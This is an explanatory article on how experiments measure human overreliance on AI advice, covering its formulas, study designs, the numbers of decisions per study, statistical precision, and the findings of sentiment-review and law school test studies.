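# Overreliance on AI Advice in Decision Experiments: Tasks, Numbers of Decisions and Findings

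## What is overreliance on AI advice, and how do experiments measure it?

Overreliance on AI advice means accepting an AI system's recommendation when it is wrong. Researchers study it where a machine proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, as when a loan officer sees a predicted risk of default or a judge sees a risk score before deciding on bail. Underreliance is the opposite failure, rejecting advice that is correct. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, and experiments have seldom found it.

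Researchers studied automation bias long before present-day AI. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, note that Parasuraman and Riley had already divided bad use of automation into misuse (relying on it too much) and disuse (relying on it too little). The experimental set-up comes from a separate line of research, the judge-advisor framework, in which psychologists gave a "judge" advice from another person and recorded how the judge used it. Around 2020, many researchers began replacing the human advisor with an AI.

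### A typical experiment

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with a basic procedure close to the standard one. The researchers recruited people through university mailing lists and an online research platform. Participants filled in a demographic questionnaire, read an introduction to the task, and then read 50 short biographies, choosing each subject's occupation from five options. The prediction of a logistic regression model, a simple statistical classifier, appeared above each biography. Ten of the predictions were wrong, and the researchers spread these errors evenly so that every block of five biographies contained exactly one.

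Participants took about 22 minutes on average and received a 10-euro voucher, and the most accurate could win 5 euros more. The researchers used two attention checks to catch people who were clicking without reading. After discarding drop-outs and invalid submissions, they had 47 participants. Some did all 50 biographies in one sitting, as is usual, and others did them in batches of five. The paper also has a table of seven earlier papers, covering eleven tasks, in which researchers found overreliance.

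Most experiments use crowdworkers, people who complete short online tasks for money on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. For *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) hired 72 of them to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They paid workers $3, plus 5 cents for each right answer and minus 2 cents for each wrong one, to encourage them to think about the cases. They trained the workers first because few people have practice at guessing incomes from census records.

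### Four outcomes and three formulas

The advice in each decision is right or wrong, and the participant accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers use several sets of names for them. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) call accepting wrong advice "overtrust" in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, while Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) call it "wrong adherence" in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. The table below shows the outcomes for an invented participant who made 50 decisions with an AI that was right on 40 of them.

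| | AI's answer is right (40 cases) | AI's answer is wrong (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepts it | 36 | 5 |
| Participant rejects it | 4 | 5 |

Three measures follow from these counts.

- Agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions = (36 + 5) ÷ 50 = 82%
- Overreliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations = 5 ÷ 10 = 50%
- Underreliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations = 4 ÷ 40 = 10%

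Overreliance in this example is measured on the ten cases where the AI is wrong, so one changed answer moves it by ten percentage points. Underreliance moves by only 2.5 points per changed answer because it is measured on the other 40 cases. Overreliance is also hard to interpret without underreliance. Someone who rejected every recommendation would have an overreliance of zero but, with two options per case, would answer only ten of the 50 cases correctly.

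Final accuracy depends on the number of options. With two options, anyone who rejects a wrong answer chooses the right one, so the invented participant is right 36 + 5 = 41 times, or 82%. This equals the agreement rate only because the participant accepted exactly half of the wrong advice. With five occupations, a person can reject the model's wrong answer and choose another wrong one, so the participant's accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 82%.

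The agreement rate alone gives very little information about how well someone decided. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate the range of accuracy that a given agreement rate allows in a task with two options. At 82% agreement with an AI that is 80% accurate, the participant could be right on as few as 62% of the cases (by accepting all ten of the AI's errors) or as many as 98% (by accepting only one). They score the quality of reliance by a person's position in that range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The invented participant's accuracy is also 82%, which gives a score of (82 − 62) ÷ (98 − 62), or about 0.56.

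Schoeffer and colleagues also use "overreliance" in a different sense from the formula above. They define it as agreeing with the AI more often than the AI is right, because anyone who accepts more than 80% of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time must be accepting some errors. By this test, an agreement rate of 82% is slight overreliance. A participant who accepted all ten wrong answers and 30 of the 40 right ones would agree exactly 80% of the time, and so would not count as over-relying.

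### Persuasion or a shared mistake?

Zhang, Tong and colleagues used a one-stage design, in which participants see the advice from the start. Suppose a biography describes a surgeon who mostly teaches, and the model wrongly predicts "professor". A participant who also answers "professor" may have been leaning towards "surgeon" until they saw the prediction, or may have reached "professor" from the biography and barely looked at the prediction. The data are the same in both cases, and both count as overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same criticism of agreement measures in general, which do not separate reliance on the AI from cases where the person's own judgement happened to match it.

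A two-stage design separates them by having participants answer alone, then see the advice and choose whether to revise their answer. In Srinivasan and Thomason's *Adjust for Trust* (2026), participants recruited through Prolific, another site for online studies, each answered 30 two-option science questions. For each question, they gave a first answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers set how often it was right. Participants earned $1 plus 10 cents for every correct final answer. After each question, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

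Srinivasan and Thomason measured reliance using only questions where the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. Excluding the other questions makes sense because *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) found that people whose first answer matched the AI's almost never changed it, so those cases provide almost no evidence of the AI's influence. Guo, Wu and colleagues build this restriction into their definition in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own choice, and they leave it undefined when the two match.

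Suppose the invented participant had two options per case. Without the AI's advice, the participant first answered correctly on 30 of the 40 cases where the AI was right and on 7 of the 10 where it was wrong, so the two disagreed on 17 cases. The participant then switched to the AI's answer in 6 of the 10 disagreements where the AI was right and in 2 of the 7 where it was wrong. As before, the participant accepted 36 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, but the measures are different.

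| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer, out of all disagreements | 8 ÷ 17 = 47% |
| Overreliance after disagreement | Switches to a wrong AI answer, out of disagreements where the AI was wrong | 2 ÷ 7 = 29% |
| Underreliance after disagreement | Refusals to switch to a right AI answer, out of disagreements where the AI was right | 4 ÷ 10 = 40% |
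| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers that the participant corrected, out of those where the AI was right | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers that the participant kept, out of those where the AI was wrong | 5 ÷ 7 = 71% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Right final answers, out of all disagreements | 11 ÷ 17 = 65% |

Counting only disagreements lowers overreliance from 50% to 29%, because three of the five accepted errors were mistakes the participant would have made anyway. It also raises underreliance from 10% to 40%, so underreliance is now the bigger problem, though it looked rare when we used final answers alone.

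The two "relative" measures come from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), and the appendix of *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their definitions. With two options, each measure equals 100% minus either the overreliance or the underreliance rate after disagreement (71% is 100% minus 29%). With more options this may not hold, because a person and an AI can give different wrong answers.

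The most obvious drawback of two-stage designs is that they leave fewer decisions to analyse. In the example, 17 of 50 decisions remain, and only seven of those involve a wrong recommendation. When *Why not both?* (2023) analysed only the initial disagreements, its tests had much less statistical power and detected no significant differences. Schoeffer and colleagues raise two further objections. People may anchor on the answer they have just given, which would make them look more independent than they would be otherwise, and many real decisions have no separate stage where the person decides alone.

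Another way around the problem is a no-AI condition, in which a separate group makes the same decisions without advice. Their errors show how hard the cases are. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, counted any wrong answer as overreliance if the AI's suggestion on that question was also wrong. The control group, which saw no suggestions, therefore also had an "over-reliance" rate, though it was lower than that of the groups that saw them. The sensible figure to report is the difference between the rates with and without advice. If people give the AI's wrong answer on three cases in ten without advice and on five in ten with it, the advice accounts for two in ten. This comparison works only for group averages and can't identify which participants were swayed by the advice.

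Overreliance can also be defined by comparison with unaided work. According to *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), a user over-relies when they try to follow AI advice on a problem they would solve more effectively alone. By that definition, a user who accepts a wrong answer to a question they couldn't have answered alone is not over-relying.

### Weight of advice

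Some judgements are numbers, and there "accept" and "reject" are too coarse. A person who estimates a borrower's risk of default at 30%, sees the AI's figure of 50% and settles on 45% has done neither. For these cases researchers use the weight of advice, which is the shift the person made divided by the shift the advice called for:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

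Here that is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it completely, and 0.5 means they moved halfway to it. The formula needs a first estimate, so it belongs to two-stage designs, and it is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice. It also does not measure whether the advice was accurate. A weight of 0.75 is helpful if the borrower's real risk is 50% and harmful if it is 20%, so researchers who want to measure overreliance this way have to compare the weights people give to good and bad advice.

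### Explanations and complementary performance

Researchers designed many of these experiments to test a remedy for overreliance, such as adding an explanation, which is information that accompanies the advice to justify it. In the biography task, some participants saw coloured highlights on the words that had moved the model towards its answer. In the income task, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy studied explanations that show how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, contributed to a particular prediction. They hoped that when the model was unsure, no attribute would stand out and people would become wary. Liu and colleagues also let people change the details of a case to see how the prediction would change.

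According to *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, explanations were supposed to help people notice when the AI's reasoning was wrong and reject its suggestion, but had not had much success at this. Researchers still split their results by whether the AI was right because averages can hide this failure. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), for instance, explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but participants were no better at overriding wrong advice.

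The larger goal is complementary performance, which Liu and colleagues define as the person and AI together being more accurate than either alone. Schoeffer and colleagues require only that the final decisions be better than the AI's alone. The invented participant meets both definitions, with 74% accuracy alone, 80% for the AI and 82% together. This person still accepted half of the wrong advice, so a team can achieve complementary performance despite a high overreliance rate.

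### How much practice varies

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 peer-reviewed studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance, selected from 729 search results. Thirteen of the studies report overreliance, ten relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance, eight underreliance, eight the agreement rate and eight the switch fraction. Twenty used a two-stage design and four a one-stage design; some used both. The participants were crowdworkers or other lay people in 20 studies, and the AI was simulated in seven.

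Studies differ in what they count as overreliance, as well as in the statistic they use. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three "views" of appropriate reliance. Suppose the participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer are all wrong. The ten studies with a "traditional" view count this as overreliance. The ten with an "appropriateness" view do not count it at all. The two with a "dominance" view, which concerns the influence that technology has over its users, would call it "detrimental reliance".

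The review itself defines overreliance inconsistently. Its main text describes accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in its appendix counts correct first answers that the participant changed to incorrect ones, and divides by all initial disagreements. This gives the invented participant 2 ÷ 17, or 12%, a third value for the same behaviour after 50% and 29%. The appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, so someone who ignored the advice would score infinity. These 22 studies are the careful ones, because Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

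There is no settled threshold for "too much" reliance either. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria in use. Reliance may be excessive when people accept advice more often than the AI is right, when they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, or when they give up right answers for wrong advice more often than they give up wrong answers for right advice. The invented participant is over-reliant by the first criterion, having accepted 82% of the advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The participant is not over-reliant by the other two, having accepted wrong advice less often than right advice (50% against 90%) and given up right answers for wrong advice less often than wrong answers for right advice (29% against 60%).

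Almost all the formulas assume that each case has one right answer and that the person either accepts or rejects the advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that generative AI output often has no fixed right answer, and that researchers have barely begun to work out what to measure in such cases.

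## How many decisions did participants make in each study?

In the seven papers that Zhang and colleagues list as examples of overreliance, each participant made between 20 and 50 decisions. Zhang and colleagues suspected that such long series make people complacent. Their table gives only the tasks and the numbers of decisions, but judging this suspicion also requires knowing how many of the AI's answers were wrong and whether participants ever found out. Most of that information is in the original papers. The counts in the table match those in the papers, although two of the 26 decisions in one study were practice.

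### The list, checked against the original papers

Participants made the most decisions, 50 each, in studies of sentiment classification, where they judged whether a review was positive or negative. *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration* (Schmidt and Biessmann) used film reviews from IMDb. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used beer reviews in one experiment and book reviews in another. Its third experiment had 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the Law School Admission Test.

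Participants in two other papers made 20 decisions each. In Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2019), they judged whether a hotel review was written by a real guest or made up by a crowdworker. Liu and colleagues used the biography task that Zhang and colleagues later borrowed, plus two sets of court data for predicting recidivism (reoffending).

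Three papers fall in between, with 26 to 40 decisions per participant. *Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) gave people 32 questions, either about whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or about whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen) asked for 40 predictions about either defendants awaiting trial or loan applicants. *To Trust or to Think* used 26 questions with pictures of meals, and participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer.

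The table below lists each data set separately, so the eleven tasks become thirteen entries. Where participants saw different cases, the number of wrong recommendations is an average (the AI's error rate times the number of decisions). A dash means that Wang and Yin's conference slides omit the detail. "MTurk" is Amazon Mechanical Turk.

| Study and task | Decisions each | AI accuracy | Wrong recommendations seen | Participants | Recruitment | Feedback on correctness |
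|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues: beer reviews | 50 | 84% | 8 | 566 | MTurk | After every decision |
| Bansal and colleagues: book reviews | 50 | 84% | 8 | 552 | MTurk | After every decision |
| Bansal and colleagues: law school test | 20 | 65% | 7 | 508 | MTurk | After every decision |
| *To Trust or to Think*: meals | 26, of which 24 count | 75% | 6 (3 per design) | 199 | MTurk | None described |
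| Green and Chen: pretrial release | 40 | AUC 0.66 | No simple count | 1,156 | MTurk | In one of six conditions |
| Green and Chen: loans | 40 | AUC 0.71 | No simple count | 732 | MTurk | In one of six conditions |
| Lai and Tan: hotel reviews | 20 | 87% | 2.6 | 720 (80 per condition) | MTurk | Practice reviews only |
| Liu and colleagues: pretrial violations | 10 + 10 | 68.4% and 55.0% | 7.7 | 1,296 | MTurk | Practice cases only |
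| Liu and colleagues: reoffending | 10 + 10 | 65.5% and 56.1% | 7.8 | 1,296 | MTurk | Practice cases only |
| Liu and colleagues: occupations | 10 + 10 | 84.1% and 76.6% | 3.9 | 1,296 | MTurk | Practice cases only |
| Schmidt and Biessmann: film reviews | 50 | 80% | 10 | 248 | MTurk | None |
| Wang and Yin: reoffending | 32 | – | – | 782 | – | – |
| Wang and Yin: forest cover | 32 | – | – | 561 | – | – |

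The participant numbers include people who saw no AI advice. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, only three of the six conditions showed the AI's predictions during the 20 decisions, so 648 of the 1,296 people in each task could have relied on them. For the law school test, Bansal and colleagues write that 508 crowdworkers took part and that 35% of them passed the screening and finished, which would leave about 178 people. But they also report 100 participants in each condition, and there were more than two conditions, so the 508 were probably the people who finished.

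The "10 + 10" in the rows for Liu and colleagues means that each participant judged ten cases that resembled the AI's training data and ten that did not. This comparison is the main idea of the study. Researchers usually test an AI on familiar cases, which makes the AI look more accurate than it would be on other cases. Liu and colleagues trained their models on only part of each data set, so that they could also test them on unfamiliar cases. For the pretrial data, the model learned from defendants aged 25 or over, and the unfamiliar cases were younger defendants. For occupations, the unfamiliar cases were short biographies. The models were less accurate on the unfamiliar cases, as the paired accuracy figures show, so participants saw more errors there.

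In the meal study, each participant answered 26 questions, in two blocks of 13 with a different interface in each block. The researchers discarded the first question of each block as practice, leaving 24 usable decisions. Six of these came with wrong advice, three in each block, which matches the simulated AI's stated accuracy of 75%. Each person therefore made only three wrong-advice decisions per AI interface, and none in a block without AI. The researchers compared their two families of AI interface on 663 wrong-advice decisions, or 221 blocks of three.

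Green and Chen's study has no count of wrong recommendations because the advice was a risk score in steps of 10%, and a score of 30% is not clearly wrong if the borrower defaults. The study measured the accuracy of each prediction with the Brier score, here 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if not. The AUC in the table is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who defaults than to one who repays. Random guessing gives 0.5, so 0.66 is modest. The AUC is not comparable with Lai and Tan's 87%.

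Zhang and colleagues label Green and Chen's pretrial task "recidivism risk assessment", which is slightly misleading because participants predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again before trial or miss a court date. Of the 300 defendants, 19% were arrested again and 23% missed court. The count of 40 decisions applies only to this study. In the earlier *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked 554 crowdworkers to make 25 predictions each on the same pretrial question.

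Whether participants received feedback matters as much as how many decisions they made. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right and displayed a running accuracy score, so by the fortieth review participants had good evidence of how often the AI failed. Schmidt and Biessmann never revealed the right answers because they wanted to avoid learning effects, so a participant could accept all ten wrong recommendations without finding out that any were wrong. Green and Chen included feedback as one of their conditions but acknowledged that people making pretrial release or lending decisions don't get it immediately.

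### Why the series had these lengths

Bansal and colleagues give the clearest reason for their number of decisions. A law school question took about a minute and a review about 17 seconds, and they worried that a longer test would tire people. At those speeds, the 50 reviews would take about 14 minutes and the 20 law school questions about 20 minutes. The average session actually lasted 13 minutes for reviews and 16 minutes for the law school test.

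Other sessions took about as long. Lai and Tan's averaged 11 minutes and the meal study's 15, and the median in Liu and colleagues' experiments was a little over nine. The number of decisions seems to have depended mostly on how many fit into a quarter of an hour of online piecework. If so, it is a poor guide to how tiring a study was. Twenty logic questions in 16 minutes may tire people as much as 50 beer reviews in 13.

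Liu and colleagues planned ten training examples before the 20 real cases, but cut them to five or six after workers in a pilot study complained that the experiment took too long. Budgets may also have affected the number of decisions. Participants in Green and Chen's earlier study could earn up to 8 cents for each of 25 predictions, and those in the later study up to 5 cents for each of 40, so the maximum bonus was $2 in both.

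The number of decisions also understates the work in two-stage designs, where participants respond twice per decision. Wang and Yin's two-stage design had 32 decisions and required 64 responses. One of Green and Chen's conditions was also two-stage and required 80 responses.

### How few errors limit precision

Only the trials with wrong advice count towards overreliance, and in these studies each person saw between about three and ten of them. Suppose someone accepts each wrong recommendation with probability p, independently of the others. After n wrong recommendations, the standard error of that person's measured rate is

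Standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true rate. The values below are for a person who would accept wrong advice half the time (p = 0.5).

| Wrong recommendations | Where this number occurs | Standard error | Chance of scoring exactly 0% or 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Lai and Tan, roughly; one interface in *To Trust or to Think* | 29 points | 25% |
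| 8 | Bansal and colleagues, reviews | 18 points | 0.8% |
| 10 | Schmidt and Biessmann | 16 points | 0.2% |

With three wrong recommendations, a participant can score only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. A quarter of people who truly follow wrong recommendations half the time would appear to follow either all or none of them. The law school test has seven errors, which gives such a person's score a standard error of 19 percentage points.

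Even ten wrong recommendations give only an imprecise estimate of one person's overreliance. Reducing the standard error to 5 percentage points would take 100 wrong recommendations. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, that means 500 decisions, or more than two hours at 17 seconds each. For underreliance, 40 correct recommendations are enough to bring the standard error below 5 points for a person who rejects 10% of them.

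Group averages are much more precise, and most of the papers' conclusions are about groups. People differ in how readily they accept advice, so the error in a group average has two sources, the variation between people and the luck in each person's few trials. Suppose true rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented but plausible figure). Then for N people who each see n errors,

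Standard error of the group average = √((0.04 + 0.21 ÷ n) ÷ N)

Here 0.04 is the variance between people (0.20²), and 0.21 is the average of p(1 − p) across them. The standard error is 2.5 percentage points with 100 people who each see ten errors, and 2.3 points with 200 people who each see three. If the ten errors come in a series of 50 decisions and the three in a series of 20, the group of 100 makes 5,000 decisions in total and the group of 200 makes 4,000.

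So a researcher who wants only a group average doesn't need a long series and can recruit more people instead. This costs more, because each new person also has to read the instructions, practise and fill in the questionnaires. It matters for Zhang and colleagues' suspicion because researchers could shorten the series without losing precision.

Showing each participant only a few AI errors is a bigger problem when researchers want to compare individuals, for instance to find out which kinds of people over-rely. Under the same assumptions, real differences between people account for only 36% of the variation in scores when each person sees three errors, and 66% when each sees ten, with chance accounting for the rest. A personality trait that predicts overreliance would therefore look like a weak predictor in the three-error study.

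### The same cases for everyone, or a random draw

These calculations don't distinguish an AI's obvious mistakes from those that would fool most people. Bansal and colleagues and Schmidt and Biessmann handled this difference by showing every participant the same 50 reviews, while Lai and Tan, Green and Chen, and Liu and colleagues spread a larger pool of cases across their participants.

A fixed set lets researchers control which cases participants see and how often the AI is wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann chose 50 film reviews of 400 to 1,000 characters, half of them positive, and made sure that the AI was equally accurate on both halves. Their model was right on 87% of the full test set of 25,000 reviews but on only 80% of these 50. Bansal and colleagues similarly picked reviews on which the AI scored 84%, close to what unaided people had achieved in pilot studies (87% on beer reviews and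 85% on book reviews). The "AI accuracy" in the table can therefore reflect the researchers' choice of cases as much as the quality of the model.

Because Bansal and colleagues controlled the AI's errors, they could also design their payments around those errors. They paid a bonus to anyone who got more than 90% of the reviews right. The AI was right on exactly 42 of the 50 (84%), so nobody could earn the bonus by always accepting its advice.

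Choosing reviews at random doesn't guarantee that every participant sees a wrong prediction. Lai and Tan's test set had 320 reviews, and at 87% accuracy the AI was wrong on about 42 of them. If each participant's 20 reviews were a random sample, about one participant in 18 would have seen no wrong predictions, and nearly a quarter would have seen one or none. An overreliance rate can't be calculated for someone who saw no errors, and that person could have scored 100% by agreeing with the AI every time.

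Results from a fixed set of cases may depend on a few unusual ones. Suppose the share of people who accept a given error varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 20 points. An average over eight errors then has a standard error of about 7 points as an estimate for the AI's errors in general, and recruiting more people does not reduce it. With Lai and Tan's 42 errors, the standard error is about 3 points. Liu and colleagues drew from 360 cases per data set, and their pools for the two court tasks contained roughly 140 errors each, which brings it below 2 points. They say they chose this design partly because results from a single set of 20 cases might hold only for those 20.

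Using a fixed set of cases is less of a problem when researchers compare two conditions, because both groups face the same cases and an unusually deceptive review affects both. But the comparison can still depend on which cases were chosen if the treatment affects some differently from others, and Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that it may. On the AI's eight errors, highlighting the words behind its answer raised accuracy for book reviews and lowered it for beer reviews. The researchers tentatively suggest that participants noticed the AI's mistakes on book reviews and learned to rely on it less, because most people working alone got those reviews right. If so, a different choice of eight errors could have reversed the result for either product.

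Large pools also have a drawback, because few people judge each case. In every condition, about 100 people judged each of Bansal and colleagues' reviews, compared with 12 per case in Liu and colleagues' experiments and five in Lai and Tan's. Green and Chen had about 26 per defendant and 16 per loan. These small numbers affect their measure of the risk score's influence, a variant of the weight of advice that mostly replaces the person's own first estimate with the average prediction for the same case by people who saw no score. With few such predictions, the average is unreliable. Green and Chen left out cases where the average and the score were less than 5 points apart, since dividing by such a small gap would produce extreme values. In the earlier study, that rule removed 112 of the 500 defendants.

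The order of the cases raises a similar problem. Bansal and colleagues used the same order for everyone who worked on a given set of reviews. If people accepted more errors towards the end, we couldn't tell whether they had become complacent or the later errors were harder to spot. In the meal study, the wrong recommendations came at the same positions for everyone, but the researchers shuffled which question filled each position, so the late errors varied between participants.

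## What did the studies of sentiment and law school test questions find?

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help when the AI is no more accurate than the person. Earlier researchers had reported that explanations made people more accurate, but in those experiments the AI alone outscored both unaided people and the people it advised. On Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, for instance, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87%. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often, even a poor explanation, tends to raise their scores. Bansal and colleagues therefore matched the AI's accuracy to that of unaided people.

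People working alone and the AI had similar but not identical accuracy. In the main experiment, people working alone were right on 82% of the beer reviews, and the AI on 84%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), by Berger, Analytis and colleagues, reanalyses the review data and reports that people working alone were right on 88% of the book reviews, and the AI on 84%. On the law school test, the AI scored 65%, and people had scored 67% in the pilot.

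In the third task, which Zhang and colleagues list as "Law School Admission Test", participants answered logic questions from a test-preparation book, each with four options and one right answer. They did not assess applicants to law school, as the label might suggest.

### What participants saw

Bansal and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of these conditions:

- No AI: the review or question alone.
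- Confidence only: the AI's answer and its confidence, such as "positive, 62.7%".
- One answer explained: the same, plus an explanation of the AI's answer.
- Two answers explained: the same, plus explanations of the AI's answer and of its second choice.
- Adaptive: one answer explained when the AI was confident and two when it was not.

For reviews, the explanations highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI's prediction, as estimated by a program called LIME. In an extra adaptive condition, one of the researchers instead picked a convincing phrase for each side. No program could produce reasonable explanations for the law school questions, so a researcher wrote them all. The preparation book explained only the right answers, so the researchers made up a supporting argument for each wrong one. When the AI was wrong on this task, participants therefore read a human-written argument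 for a wrong answer.

Every group that received AI advice also saw the AI's confidence, so the experiment measured the effect of adding explanations to a confidence score.

### Bonuses

Participants earned 5 cents for each review they got right, plus a bonus of 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. Always accepting the AI's advice paid $2.10, with no bonus. Getting four more reviews right would have raised this to $2.80.

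Participants had less incentive to question the AI's advice on the law school test. They earned 30 cents per right answer, plus $1, $2 or $3 for getting 30%, 50% or 85% right. Always accepting the advice gave 13 right answers out of 20, worth at least $5.90, or $6.65 with the fixed payments of 75 cents. Participants earned $6.30 on average. On reviews, the same strategy would have paid $2.85, less than the average of $3.35. The averages include people who had no AI, but always accepting the advice clearly paid better, relative to the average, on the law school test.

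### Explanations did not raise overall accuracy

On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People who saw confidence scores also did better than either the AI or people alone on the other two tasks, book reviews and law school test questions. Their relative gain over people alone was 20.1% on the law school test but only 2.2% on book reviews, which would put their book-review accuracy at about 90%.

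Explanations did not improve on this. With one answer explained, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. The table gives the p-values for differences in accuracy. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school test |
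|---|---|---|---|
| One answer explained vs confidence only | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive vs confidence only | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.87 |
| One answer explained vs two | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Adaptive, researcher's phrases vs LIME's | 0.19 | 0.43 | – |

The beer review study was large enough for its non-significant result to be informative. With about 100 people per condition and standard deviations of 5 and 6 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of explaining one answer runs from about −2.5 to +0.5 points. A useful gain in accuracy is therefore very unlikely.

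### Adaptive explanations

Bansal and colleagues came up with adaptive explanations after a pilot on beer reviews, which had 50 people per condition and used a simpler model. Explaining one answer gave slightly better results overall, but explaining two gave better results when the AI was wrong, presumably because the second explanation made people consider the alternative. Since an AI's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, the researchers decided to show the second explanation only when confidence was low.

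The cut-off was the AI's median confidence, about 89% for both beer and book reviews, so 25 reviews of each kind fell on each side. For each kind, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the low-confidence half. Participants in the adaptive condition therefore saw a counter-argument for nearly every error.

The adaptive explanations seem to have made people more sceptical of low-confidence advice, which they agreed with less often than people who saw only one answer explained. But scepticism was not enough to raise accuracy, because the AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews. Someone who accepted all the high-confidence advice and rejected all the rest would have been right on 24 + 7 = 31 of the 50 reviews, or 62%. To do well, people had to catch the AI's one high-confidence error and judge the low-confidence reviews correctly themselves, and Bansal and colleagues could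 not tell whether the second explanation helped them judge those reviews.

With only a confidence score to go on, people can do well by accepting the AI's confident answers and judging the rest themselves. For the beer reviews, accepting the AI's 25 confident answers would give 24 right answers, and judging the other 25 reviews with the 82% accuracy of unaided people would add 20.5. The total is 44.5 out of 50, or 89%, which is what the confidence-only group achieved. This calculation is rough because the doubtful reviews may be harder than average for people too. Of the 90 participants who wrote that they had used the confidence scores, 27% described a rule of this kind, with a cut-off below which they distrusted the AI. The cut-offs averaged 83% for beer and 89% for books.

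Participants liked the adaptive explanations with phrases chosen by a researcher. On beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of the confidence-only group. But participants who saw these explanations were no more accurate than those who saw LIME's highlights.

### What happened when the AI was wrong

Bansal and colleagues attribute the lack of an overall gain to two effects that cancelled out. On beer reviews and law school test questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the AI made few errors, even a large effect on accuracy in those cases can barely change the average. For example, if explanations lowered accuracy by 10 points on the eight beer reviews the AI got wrong and raised it by 0.7 points on the other 42, overall accuracy would fall by only about one point.

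The highlights may have worked partly as a reading aid. In the comments that the researchers analysed, 29 people wrote that they had used the explanations to skim the text, and 17 that they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Skimming is risky when the AI is wrong. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, and the AI wrongly calls it positive, a hurried reader may read only the highlighted opening.

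Book reviews were the exception, where explanations raised accuracy by 5% on the reviews that the AI got wrong. The researchers suggested that most people could spot these errors unaided. We can check this using Berger and colleagues' calculation that an unaided person and the AI disagreed on 30% of beer reviews and 22% of book reviews. With only two options, one of them must be right whenever they disagree, so we can use their accuracy scores to work out how often each was right. For books, only the person was right on 13% of reviews and only the AI on 9%, which matches the four-point gap between their scores. The table converts the results into numbers of reviews.

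| Average for an unaided person | Beer reviews | Book reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, out of 50 | 41 | 44 |
| Right answers on the AI's 8 errors | 7 | 6.5 |
| Wrong answers on the 42 reviews the AI got right | 8 | 4.5 |

On their own, people correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, but they did at least as well on the beer reviews it got wrong. The obviousness of the AI's errors therefore can't explain the difference between the products. Elsewhere in their paper, Bansal and colleagues give the opposite explanation, that the AI's errors overlapped more with people's errors on books than on the other tasks. The calculation supports that explanation.

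The clearer difference is in the last row. The AI could correct about eight of a person's mistakes on beer reviews but only four or five on book reviews. Participants got feedback after every review and could notice this. About 30% of the book-review participants whose comments the researchers analysed wrote that they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the law school test. One beer-review participant, after several mistakes, "just switched to going with Marvin's recommendation every time" (Marvin was the AI's name).

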